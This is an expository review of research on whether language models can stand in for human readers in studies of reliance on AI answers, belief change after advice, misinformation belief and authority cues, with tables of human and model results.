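Nobody has repeated the human study, so the figure of 3.5 points for a repeat comes from a simulation. Wang and Hu drew two artificial samples from the published rates and compared them. They assumed 200 decisions behind each strong and weak rate (50 people × 4 questions) and 500 behind each moderate one. They also treated every decision as independent, but decisions by the same person are not, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

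The human table is a weak test of subject effects. If two identical studies would typically differ by 3.5 points, the 4.6-point error from ignoring subject altogether isn't much larger than sampling noise. In Wang and Hu's main calculation, only eight of the 30 human differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, and all eight compare mathematics or algebra with philosophy, religion or law. Mistral Small got the direction right for four of them.

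Qwen 7B got seven of the eight right, which would make it the best model for choosing which subjects to study, although it had the largest error in level. But it relied on almost no confident answers in philosophy, religion or law, so its success amounts to one correct prediction, that people rely more on AI for mathematics. Of the 120 possible ways to shuffle the five subject names, 12 do at least as well. This result is too weak to justify using the model to screen other subjects.

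### Matching the question to the agent's specialty

*REL-A.I.* always paired mathematics questions with the mathematics agent, so a difference between subjects could come from the questions or from the specialty that the agent claimed. Wang and Hu separated the two by showing every question with each of the five specialties. A question about Jainism, for example, might come with an agent for law. With three markers and two option orders, this made 2,700 prompts for each of three models.

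Mistral Small relied on strongly worded answers at these rates (rounded to whole per cent), with matching specialties in bold:

| Question | Mathematics agent | Algebra agent | Philosophy agent | Religion agent | Law agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **43** | 36 | 29 | 20 | 31 |
| Algebra | 38 | **36** | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| Philosophy | 35 | 30 | **52** | 44 | 42 |
| Religion | 18 | 16 | 38 | **49** | 31 |
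| Law | 29 | 23 | 36 | 29 | **33** |

Claiming to specialise in mathematics raised reliance on an agent for mathematics questions and lowered it for religion questions. These effects cancelled out in the average over all questions, where reliance was 32.4% for the mathematics agent and 32.8% for the law agent. Reliance on an agent whose specialty matched the question was on average 13.3 points higher than on the other four agents, and this gap ranged from about 4 points for law to about 23 for religion.

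The rates also depend on how close the agent's field is to the question's. The mathematics agent had a slightly higher rate than the algebra agent on algebra questions, and the philosophy agent had a higher rate than the law agent on law questions. Matching the fields raised the rate by 23.7 points for Qwen 72B and 6.9 for Qwen 7B. This gain almost disappeared with weak markers, when the Qwen models relied on hardly any answers anyway.

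These gains can't be compared with human results, because the human players never saw a mismatched agent. People might well respond the same way, since it makes sense to trust a religion specialist more on religion. The crossover shows that a stated specialty strongly affects some simulated readers, which matters when using them to test authority cues, but it doesn't show whether the effect is too large.

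Some differences between the sets of questions remained after averaging over the specialties. The models may rely more on answers to questions they could answer themselves. Hiding the answers prevents a model from rejecting an answer because it knows a better one, but its own knowledge could still affect how hard a question seems. Wang and Hu had no answer key for the questions, so they couldn't check this.

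### Persona prompts

The original players were 50 different people, but the default prompts didn't describe a particular person. In the first protocol, Wang and Hu also tried eight persona prompts that combined three traits: how familiar the person was with trivia, whether they usually checked answers, and whether they used chat assistants.

The personas changed Phi-3.5-mini the most. Its average error in reliance level fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error in subject effects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Most of the improvement in level came from weakly worded answers, where its average reliance fell from 77% to 35%, still well above the 9% for people. Replacing weak markers with strong ones raised its reliance by 47 points with personas and 16 points without them, compared with 77 points for people.

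The personas lowered the model's acceptance rates, which improved the levels but probably also made the subject effects worse. A model that accepts almost everything has little room to treat subjects differently, so lower rates let its differences between subjects show. With weak markers, the model's gap between religion and philosophy widened from 19 points to 35, compared with less than one point among people.

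The other models changed little. Qwen 0.5B still looked up every answer, and Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B stayed far below the human rates for strong markers. Persona prompts have a mixed record on surveys too. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared answers from two open models with more than 70,000 real answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse, with the largest distortions in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

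A simulated user's persona may also change when the evaluator changes the wording of an answer. A short description leaves most of a person's traits open, and the model fills them in from everything in the prompt, including the text being tested. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting change "user drift". A simulated reader who sees "I'm certain it's" might become a more trusting person than one who sees "I'm not sure it's", even if both began with the same description. The difference in reliance would then reflect both the wording and the difference between the two readers.

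To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something that the experiment couldn't have changed, such as their race. They compare the answers *z* under two conditions with

½ Σ |*P*(*z* | condition 1) − *P*(*z* | condition 2)|

which is 0 when the answers are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap. For example, if 60% of simulated readers say they usually check facts after seeing a confident answer, and 80% say so after a hedged one, the distance is 0.2. Small samples give a distance above zero by chance, so an evaluator should compare it with the distance between two runs of the same condition.

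Lin and colleagues reduced the bias by adding details to the persona, but only details relevant to the experiment helped reliably. Others had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse. For studies of reliance, the habit of checking answers is an obvious detail to fix in advance. Wang and Hu's personas did fix it, but Phi-3.5-mini's subject effects still got worse, so controlling drift doesn't guarantee that simulated users will match people.

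### Option order and other details of the prompt

Swapping which letter meant "rely" changed the 15 rates by an average of 4.1 points for Qwen 7B and 7 to 8 points for the other three models. Individual rates changed by up to 12.5 points for Mistral Small and 24.8 for Qwen 32B. Among people, rates differed between subjects by at most about 10 points, so an evaluator who used only one letter order could easily mistake the effect of the order for an effect of subject.

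Wang and Hu averaged over the two option orders, which removes a constant preference for one letter. But order also affects people, and averaging doesn't make the simulated reader respond to it as they do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that models can miss the size or direction of an order effect that people show in a US election survey. If the real product always shows "use this answer" first, the evaluator needs to know how people respond to that layout.

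Processing identical prompts in groups of ten instead of four changed the probability for a single prompt by up to 21.5 points for Qwen 7B and 2.6 for Mistral Small. The averages for each subject and marker changed by less than 2 points, so this variation matters mainly to an evaluator who wants to label individual answers as likely to mislead.

Wang and Hu also tried the greeting "I'm happy to help!" on the small models. It raised reliance by 3.0 points for Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 for Qwen 7B and 9.2 for Mistral 7B, and had no effect on Qwen 0.5B. The increase for Phi is close to the 2.9 points the same greeting added among people. But the experiment with people used different questions, which are unpublished, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

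### Which conclusions survive the limits

The human benchmark comes from 50 people in the United States, but sampling error can't explain the mismatch in level. Wang and Hu estimate that a new sample of the same size would differ from the published rates by about 1.8 points on average, compared with 22.5 for the best model. The reconstructed marker assignments probably matter little too, because people relied on strongly worded answers at similar rates in all five subjects, which suggests that the particular question has little effect.

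Both problems are more serious for the subject effects, which are only a few points in size. Each subject has four strongly worded questions, so one that looked unusually hard could shift a human rate by several points. Qwen 72B's errors are too large to be explained this way, but the comparison between Mistral Small's error of 8.3 points and the 4.6 points from assuming no effect is less certain.

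The choice of models is a bigger limitation. All are open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, and Wang and Hu ran the largest in a compressed form that may have altered its responses. They tested no frontier model, and nobody seems to have rerun the hidden-answer game on one since. Two studies from November 2026 give some idea of what to expect from frontier models, though neither measures reliance.

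Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, simulated 15 social science experiments with three frontier models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The smaller model's effect sizes were off by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the frontier models' were off by 1.3 to 3.9. The frontier models' simulated participants answered too much alike. A standardised effect is the difference between two groups divided by the variation within them, so the effect grows when the variation shrinks.

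A reliance rate in percentage points involves no such division, so frontier models won't necessarily exaggerate it in the same way. But a simulated reader that nearly always makes the same choice will produce rates close to 0% or 100%. A strong marker could then shift the rate by nearly 100 points if it changes that choice, or by almost nothing if it doesn't. The small wording effects in Wang and Hu's models are therefore a poor guide to whether a frontier model would overstate or understate the effect.

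The other study, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), concerns answers that users can see. It uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had endorsed or challenged something the user had said, and compares the user's actual reply with one simulated by GPT-6 Luna. When the assistant had endorsed a correct claim, 7% of real users and 16% of simulated users pushed back. When it had endorsed an incorrect claim, 12% of real users and 58% of simulated users did. GPT-6.1 Sol behaved much like Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong. Telling Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown reduced the gap between its pushback rates for correct and incorrect positions from 41 percentage points to 31.

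GPT-6.1 Sol also judged which claims were correct, so "incorrect" partly means that a model related to Luna disagreed. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, real users also pushed back more on errors, with the rate rising from 14% to 27%, compared with 25% to 50% for Luna. Pushing back isn't the same as refusing to use an answer, but the pattern looks like competence leakage, which in a test of reliance would make a strong model reject wrong answers that many people would accept. The hidden-answer game can't detect this problem, so even a frontier model that matched all 15 human rates would need to be compared separately with people who can read the whole answer.

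## Changing one's mind after advice or argument

Players in the hidden-answer game decided whether to rely on an AI without first committing to an answer of their own. Outside the game, people often have a view before they ask. A patient who believes that antibiotics cure colds has to give up that belief to accept a correct answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises past research which found that people are less likely to take advice when they are confident in their first judgement, and more likely to take it when the task is hard or the source seems reliable. To predict whether an AI will change people's minds, a simulated reader therefore has to start with the same view as the people it simulates and hold it as firmly as they do.

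### Weight on advice

In a typical experiment, people make an estimate, see someone else's, and then make a final one. Weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People tend to give an adviser's estimate less weight than their own first estimate, often less than would make them most accurate.

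As with reliance on moderate markers, different patterns of behavior can produce the same average. An average weight on advice of 0.3 may mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopt it outright and the rest don't move.

The weight people give to advice is also a poor measure of whether their trust is well placed. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, then received advice from a GPT model and could revise their answers. They did not give significantly more weight to correct advice than to incorrect advice. Neither adding a written justification nor saying that the advice came from a human "expert" instead of an "AI chatbot" made a significant difference.

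### Simulated participants who follow advice

In *ChatGPT is a people pleaser, especially when taking human vs. AI advice*, Rieger and Roesler (2026) compared simulated participants with people in an advice-taking task. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* that the simulated participants moved towards the advice far more readily than people did. They also varied much less and rarely kept their first judgement. The title of Rieger and Roesler's paper suggests that the simulated participants complied more with human advice than with AI advice, so the error may be smaller in studies of AI advice.

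Too much movement can reverse an evaluator's conclusion. Suppose that first estimates and advice are both right on average, with independent errors whose variances are σ₁² and σ₂². A person who gives the advice a weight of *w* then has an expected squared error of

(1 − *w*)²σ₁² + *w*²σ₂²

which is smallest when *w* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). If the adviser is exactly as accurate as the person, the best weight is 0.5. Set both variances to 1, and suppose that people give the advice a weight of 0.3 while simulated readers give it 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.58 for people and 0.82 for the simulated readers, compared with 0.50 at the best weight. People in this invented case rely on the advice too little, but the simulation shows them relying on it too much. An evaluator who responded by adding a warning would probably make people's estimates worse.

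Simulated people also conform more than real people do when they see what others think. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 341 people who rated how true statements about immigration or about oil and fuel were, then saw other participants' ratings and could change their own. Twelve open models went through the same steps, each time playing one of the participants from a description of their demographics and personality.

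The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far others' average rating was from a person's first rating and how far the person then moved their rating. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, up to 0.55, and the difference was significant for eight of them. The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes only weakly matched those of the individuals they were simulating.

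Some of the extra conformity may come from the method. A person's first rating is used to calculate both their gap to the others and their later change, so anyone who starts unusually low by chance has a large gap and is likely to rate higher next time, even if they ignore the others. Proma and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes answers more random, which could strengthen this effect. Their prompt also asked for a rationale "explaining your update", which implies that the rating had changed. An evaluator could rerun such a test with a prompt that offers "keep my view" as an equal option.

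Models sometimes give other people too little weight. When pairs of models made risky choices together in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), they gave their partner's preferences less weight than people did, and were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their own reward. The task concerned preferences rather than facts. The models also got their attitudes to risk from personas, which the paper suggests may have made them behave more predictably than people. A simulated reader may therefore yield too easily on facts while holding too firmly to preferences spelled out in its prompt.

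### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

Pohl and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models can predict how a particular person's view will change. They analysed answers from 391 people in the UK on three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, people rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated it again. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings. People also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

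Six models then simulated every participant. The prompt included the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, along with the comments that the person had read. The models had to predict the final rating. The table shows how far the predictions were from people's real final ratings, in points on the five-point scale:

| Model | Average difference (people minus simulation) | Average size of error |
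|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

After a correction for testing six models, only Llama's average difference from people was statistically significant. On average, the others ended up about where people did. But GPT-5 Mini, which had the smallest average difference, had the second-largest errors about individuals.

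The two columns can disagree because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the first but not in the second. Suppose four people end at 2, 1, −1 and −2, and a simulation puts all four at 0. The average difference is zero, but the simulation is off by an average of 1.5 points per person. In the real simulations, most of the models made a milder version of this error, putting too many people at neutral and too few at the extremes. All six produced a spread of final views that differed significantly from the human one.

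Averages also concealed an effect of wording that appeared in Gemini's simulated participants but not in people. Half of the participants saw the statement "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and the rest saw its opposite. The comments lowered people's support for a basic income by similar amounts under both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points when they saw the statement in favour and by 0.05 when they saw the one against. Gemini showed this effect even though it had the smallest individual errors of the six models.

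These errors are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as a simulation in which nobody changes their mind. Its average error would equal the average size of people's actual shifts, which might be fairly small because most people kept their first view or moved little. The main comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it can't show whether the models' predictions were better than copying the first rating they had been given.

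### Many small shifts in place of a few large ones

Simulated users changed their views more often than people did, but tended to shift less each time, so the average shift was only slightly larger in the simulations.

Whether the simulation exaggerates persuasion depends on what the evaluator counts. In an invented example with ten real people and ten simulated users, three people move by two points and seven keep their view, while seven simulated users move by one point and three keep theirs. The average shift is 0.6 points for the people and 0.7 for the simulation, which looks like a good match. But an evaluator who counts how many were influenced would find three people and seven simulated users. One who counts how many moved from "disagree" to "agree" could find up to three people and no simulated users.

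Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may tend to make a change whenever the prompt mentions that they can, though they didn't test this. The average effect here was about right but arose in the wrong way, whereas general replications of social science experiments found inflated effects.

The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the three comments with the ranking from that person's simulation. The score is the number of pairs of comments ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total of three pairs. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The six models' average scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02.

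People disagreed so much that some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, so no model could have done very well by finding comments that everyone likes. The models didn't reproduce this disagreement, and each tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was simulating. An evaluator who asked simulated readers to choose the most persuasive of three explanations could therefore get nearly unanimous answers that had no relation to what any given person would choose.

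People can also find an argument convincing without acting on it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advisers shared more facts than human advisers and justified their recommendations more often. People rated the AI advisers as more convincing but did not donate more to charity. A simulated reader that changes its mind more with each added reason would have predicted larger donations.

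### Where the starting view comes from

The results so far depend on giving the models each person's real first rating. Pohl and colleagues also had the models generate that rating from the rest of the person's description. All six got the distribution of first ratings wrong, again with too few people at the extremes. When the models then simulated the effect of the comments from these starting points, each model's average final rating differed significantly from people's, whereas only Llama's had when the models were given the real first ratings.

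Knowing a person's starting view helps so much because it accounts for most of their final view. Three Reddit comments add little to what someone already knows about weight-loss drugs. If a model starts with the wrong view, its final view will usually be wrong too, even if it responds to the comments exactly as the person would.

Errors in the starting view can also come from the model's own knowledge. In Proma and colleagues' study, people's average first rating of the statements was about 2.25 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The average was 2.55 for models that answer directly and 1.45 for models that reason before answering. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at spotting them. If so, this competence leakage had corrected many false beliefs before any attempt at persuasion,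 and such a simulation could show little persuasion because few of its simulated people started with the false belief.

In a simulation with many rounds, the final view from one round becomes the starting view for the next, so errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They tested only a single round, so how quickly drift would grow is unknown.

Adding more demographic and personality details did not solve the problem. When Pohl and colleagues looked for traits that predicted how far people's views shifted, the main predictors were the person's initial view, the topic and their familiarity with it. No demographic or personality trait predicted the shifts, apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers. Adding details that don't predict people's shifts can't make a simulation of those shifts more accurate, and it can make it less accurate.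 In simulations by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 32B, shifts varied with the person's agreeableness, and in those by GPT-5.2 they varied with ethnicity and qualifications, though none of these traits made a noticeable difference among the real participants.

The researchers then removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts for three models. The average difference from people hardly changed. For example, removing both moved it from 0.118 to 0.129 for Llama and from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 Mini. This test is limited because the average difference could stay the same even if personas made individual predictions better or worse. A stronger reason to expect little from these traits is that they were not linked to people's own shifts, which fits the mixed results for persona prompts in the reliance task.

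Larger models may do better. In a test of two model families, Google's Gemma 4 made smaller individual errors as its size increased, with the largest version off by 0.69 points. Qwen3.5 followed the same trend less strictly. But size had no consistent relation to whether a model was biased on average. The newest models in the study date from early 2026.

### Simulated belief in misinformation

Surveys about misinformation help explain why giving a model a description of a person is a poor substitute for asking that person what they believe. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three surveys with a total of 1,571 respondents. Respondents rated false claims, such as one that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. Models then answered the same questions from detailed profiles of the respondents' demographics,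 attitudes (such as trust in science), media habits and the people they talked to.

The simulated answers exaggerated two relationships. One was the link between believing a claim and being willing to share it. The other was the link between a person's profile and their beliefs, measured as the share of the variation in belief that a statistical model could predict from the profile:

| Survey | Belief and sharing, correlation: people | Simulation | Belief predicted from profile: people | Simulation |
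|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health (US) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change (US) | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics (South Korea) | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

Part of this exaggeration comes from the analysis. For these figures, Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of 13 model set-ups for each simulated respondent, while each real respondent answered only once. Averaging reduces random variation, which raises correlations and makes answers easier to predict. A single model would probably show weaker links than those in the table, but the gaps are so large that averaging is unlikely to explain them all.

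The human figures matter more for an evaluator who has to supply a starting view. In the public health survey, a long profile accounted for only 7% of the differences in what people believed, and in the climate survey the figure was 10%. The rest of what made one person believe a claim and another reject it was missing from the profiles, so no model could have recovered it. Accounting for 7% and 10% of the differences corresponds to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.32, and the simulated beliefs had correlations of 0.24 and 0.29 with the respondents' own. The measures aren't identical, but on these two surveys the models seem to have used the profiles about as well as a statistical model fitted to the real answers. They did much worse on willingness to share, where the correlation was only 0.02 in the Korean survey.

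The simulated answers also depended on different parts of the profile than people's answers did. Information about whom people talked to helped predict both their belief and their sharing. Removing it made almost no difference to predictions of the simulated answers, which followed attitudes and habits. Choi and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom mentioned a person's contacts.

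People sometimes share a claim they doubt, because it is funny or shows which side they are on, and sometimes keep quiet about one they believe. A simulated reader that treats believing a claim as nearly the same as sharing it would probably also treat believing an AI's answer as nearly the same as using it. The surveys measured willingness to share, not actual sharing, so the link between people's beliefs and their behaviour could be even weaker than the surveys found.

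### Overstated persuasion and missing resistance

If simulated readers change their minds too easily, a study that uses them will overstate both the harm an AI's false claims do to people who started out right and the good a correction does for people who started out wrong. A developer testing whether a chatbot can talk people out of a false medical belief could get an encouraging result that would not hold for real patients.

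A reader shows well-placed trust by changing its mind when the AI is right and keeping its view when the AI is wrong. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people switched to the AI's answer only somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A simulated reader that always switched would accept bad advice as readily as good, and would not show the benefit of the disclaimer, which helped people tell the two apart on those questions.

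People can be much better than simulated users at telling whether an argument supports the correct answer. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants tried to persuade others of an answer to a puzzle. Persuaders who had to argue against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 26% when arguing for a wrong one. A simulated user that was persuaded 90% of the time in both cases would overstate the success rate of arguments for wrong answers by 64 percentage points and of arguments for correct answers by 16.

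Simulated users changed their minds too much in Pohl and colleagues' study, but other evidence shows that they push back against an assistant's mistakes far more than real users do. The difference is probably that Pohl and colleagues' topics were matters of opinion, so the models had no correct answer to draw on. On a factual question, competence leakage can make the person the model is playing seem to have good judgement.

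An evaluator can separate the two errors by giving the simulated reader a first answer and varying whether that answer is right, whether the AI's advice is right, and whether the model simulating the reader knows the truth. If the reader resists advice only when the model knows the truth, the model's knowledge is leaking into the simulation. If the reader almost never keeps its first answer on questions where the model doesn't know the truth, it is too easily persuaded. The evaluator also needs to measure how often people keep their first answers under the same conditions, because some people give way every time.

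Real first answers can also be reused, because people give them before they see any advice. One set can be the starting point for simulations of many AI systems and many wordings, which reduces the data collection needed. The simulated readers then start from real answers, but how far they move after the advice is still the model's prediction.

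## How models and people weigh authority and tone

An answer that cites a journal or is attributed to a doctor can persuade people whether or not it is right. Many studies have measured how such authority cues affect language models, but most record the model's own judgement, not its prediction of how a person would react. These studies therefore show a bias in the model, and researchers have to check for each cue whether people share it.

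### Expert labels

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, ran two experiments on four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models answered 900 yes-or-no questions, split equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. In the first experiment, the models were also told that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time whoever gave it, so knowing the source didn't help a model judge whether the answer was right.

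Larger groups had more influence, and experts had the most. When nine others had given a wrong answer, the models gave the same wrong answer at these rates:

| Source of the wrong answer | Reading | Reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| Nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the models about as much as other models did. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, since the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no advice. Wrong answers from nine experts raised the error rate on the reading questions by about 25 percentage points, while wrong answers from nine other models raised it by about 5.

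In the second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the models changed their original answer to a reading question, they moved towards the expert 91% of the time, but towards a friend only 40% of the time. These figures hide how rarely the models changed their answers at all, which was in 7% of cases with an expert and 4% with a friend. Each question appeared twice, with the two advisers swapping answers, so the rate at which models gave way to a human who contradicted them is

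2 × (share of answers changed) × (share of changes towards the human)

This comes to about 13% for an expert and 3% for a friend. The expert label still mattered a lot, but the models usually kept their own answers.

No people took part in either experiment. Research on persuasion has long found that people give experts more weight, but an expert label made no significant difference to the students in Zhang's 2023 experiment. An expert label clearly affects models, as do the stated specialties that Wang and Hu tested, but nobody has shown that these effects are the same size in people.

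Formal titles affect models much less. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and asked which fact was right. They then named a source for each table and measured how much the models' answer probabilities changed. An academic title had only a weak effect. Most models also slightly preferred women as sources, whereas the human studies the paper cites found that people consider men more credible. The models' bias would therefore predict the wrong direction of gender bias in people, although the human studies used different materials.

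### Citations

People trust an AI's answer more when it comes with a citation, even an irrelevant one. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants these were links taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

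Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). They had less trust in the answers they checked, but existing doubts may have prompted them to check. The test comparing zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, though each person gave about ten, so its significance level overstates the strength of the evidence.

Ding and colleagues didn't test any models as readers. A matched comparison does exist for a related question, which of two answers readers prefer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. Four open models then chose between the same answers. The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is

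−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four sources once each scores 2, while one that cites a single source four times scores 0. The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of being preferred, in percentage points:

| | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
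| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |

All four models, like people, preferred diverse citations, but the effect was three to four times as large in the models. Llama's response to the number of citations was fairly close to people's, Skywork overreacted, and the other two models showed no clear effect. Testing the models only on citation diversity would not have revealed these differences between them.

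Part of the exaggeration may come from the prompt's instruction to assess "appropriate use of citations". Only the researchers could open the cited sources, which may also have contributed. The study measured preference rather than trust, so it provides little evidence about whether a citation would make these models accept a wrong answer.

References seemed to have little influence on language models in 2024. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They counted how often a model's answer matched each passage, then edited the passages and counted again. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding an opening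 sentence that said the text was about the question made a passage considerably more convincing.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore signs of quality that matter to people. But their evidence about people comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites, and nobody showed people the passages used to test the models.

Newer results show that models do respond to a source when the prompt names it. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one, and 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This is consistent with the 2024 finding, because Wan and colleagues left out the passages' web addresses and tested references inside the text. A model that responds to "according to the health ministry" may not respond to a footnote.

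### Human or AI authorship

The label "written by a human" made people much worse at spotting bad arguments, but had almost no effect on models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw one authorship label on every comment, or no label. All the comments had in fact been written by people with AI assistance. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

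| Label | Logic of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

People rated sound comments at about 3.84 regardless of the label. The human label raised their trust only in flawed comments, which narrowed the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points without a label to 0.5 with it.

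GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments with the same instructions, and their ratings of logic did not differ significantly between any two labels. They rated sound comments 0.7, 1.2 and 0.7 points higher than flawed ones, respectively. People who saw no label were better than all three models at telling sound comments from flawed ones, and people who saw the human label were worse than all three. An evaluator who used these models to test the human label would have concluded that it was harmless.

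Other models do respond to such labels in other tasks. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers with different labels, and found that it favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as written by a language model, and both over those labelled as by an unknown author. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed how often it chose the first answer by 7 percentage points on everyday explanations and 14 on creative writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed that rate by 18 points. GPT-4o saw two labels side by side, which may have made the contrast more noticeable, while Nahar and colleagues showed their models one comment at a time.

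The judges in that 2026 paper also favoured answers labelled as recent but rarely mentioned the date in their written reasons. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to find out which cue affected its judgement.

When models combine advice, the human label can count slightly against the adviser. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave GPT-4 two numerical predictions and had it produce a final one. They measured the weight on the first prediction as

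|second − final| / (|first − final| + |second − final|)

so if the predictions are 100 and 200 and the model settles on 160, the first gets a weight of 40%. In one experiment, labelling an adviser as human lowered its weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with giving no label, while labelling it as a machine made no significant difference. The paper calls this human aversion, but such a small effect would rarely change a decision. GPT-4's stated trust in the advisers showed no significant difference between the labels in that experiment. The study had no human participants to compare with GPT-4.

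Bo and colleagues compared their models' stated trust with people's, task by task, using a 2019 survey by Castelo and colleagues. People trusted a human expert more than an algorithm in 77% of tasks. Five of the eight older models did so in every task, and models tended to favour the human most strongly in the same tasks as people did. The models seem to match people fairly well in which source they favour and in which tasks they favour it most, but they were too uniform.

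The match had largely disappeared when Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average preference for humans was close to zero, and the models more often rated the algorithm higher. Bo and colleagues warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people. But the human survey predates ChatGPT, and people's views may have changed too. In the 2026 donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, people rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy than a human one. Only a new human survey could show whether people's preferences have changed in the same way as the models'.

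### Majorities and repetition

A claim can also gain authority because many people make it. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models count the sources behind a claim or just react to seeing it more than once. One table came from a government source, which models usually preferred, and the conflicting information came from social media. The table shows how far the models' preferences moved, on average, compared with a single social media source:

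| How the social media claim appeared | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 34 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 |

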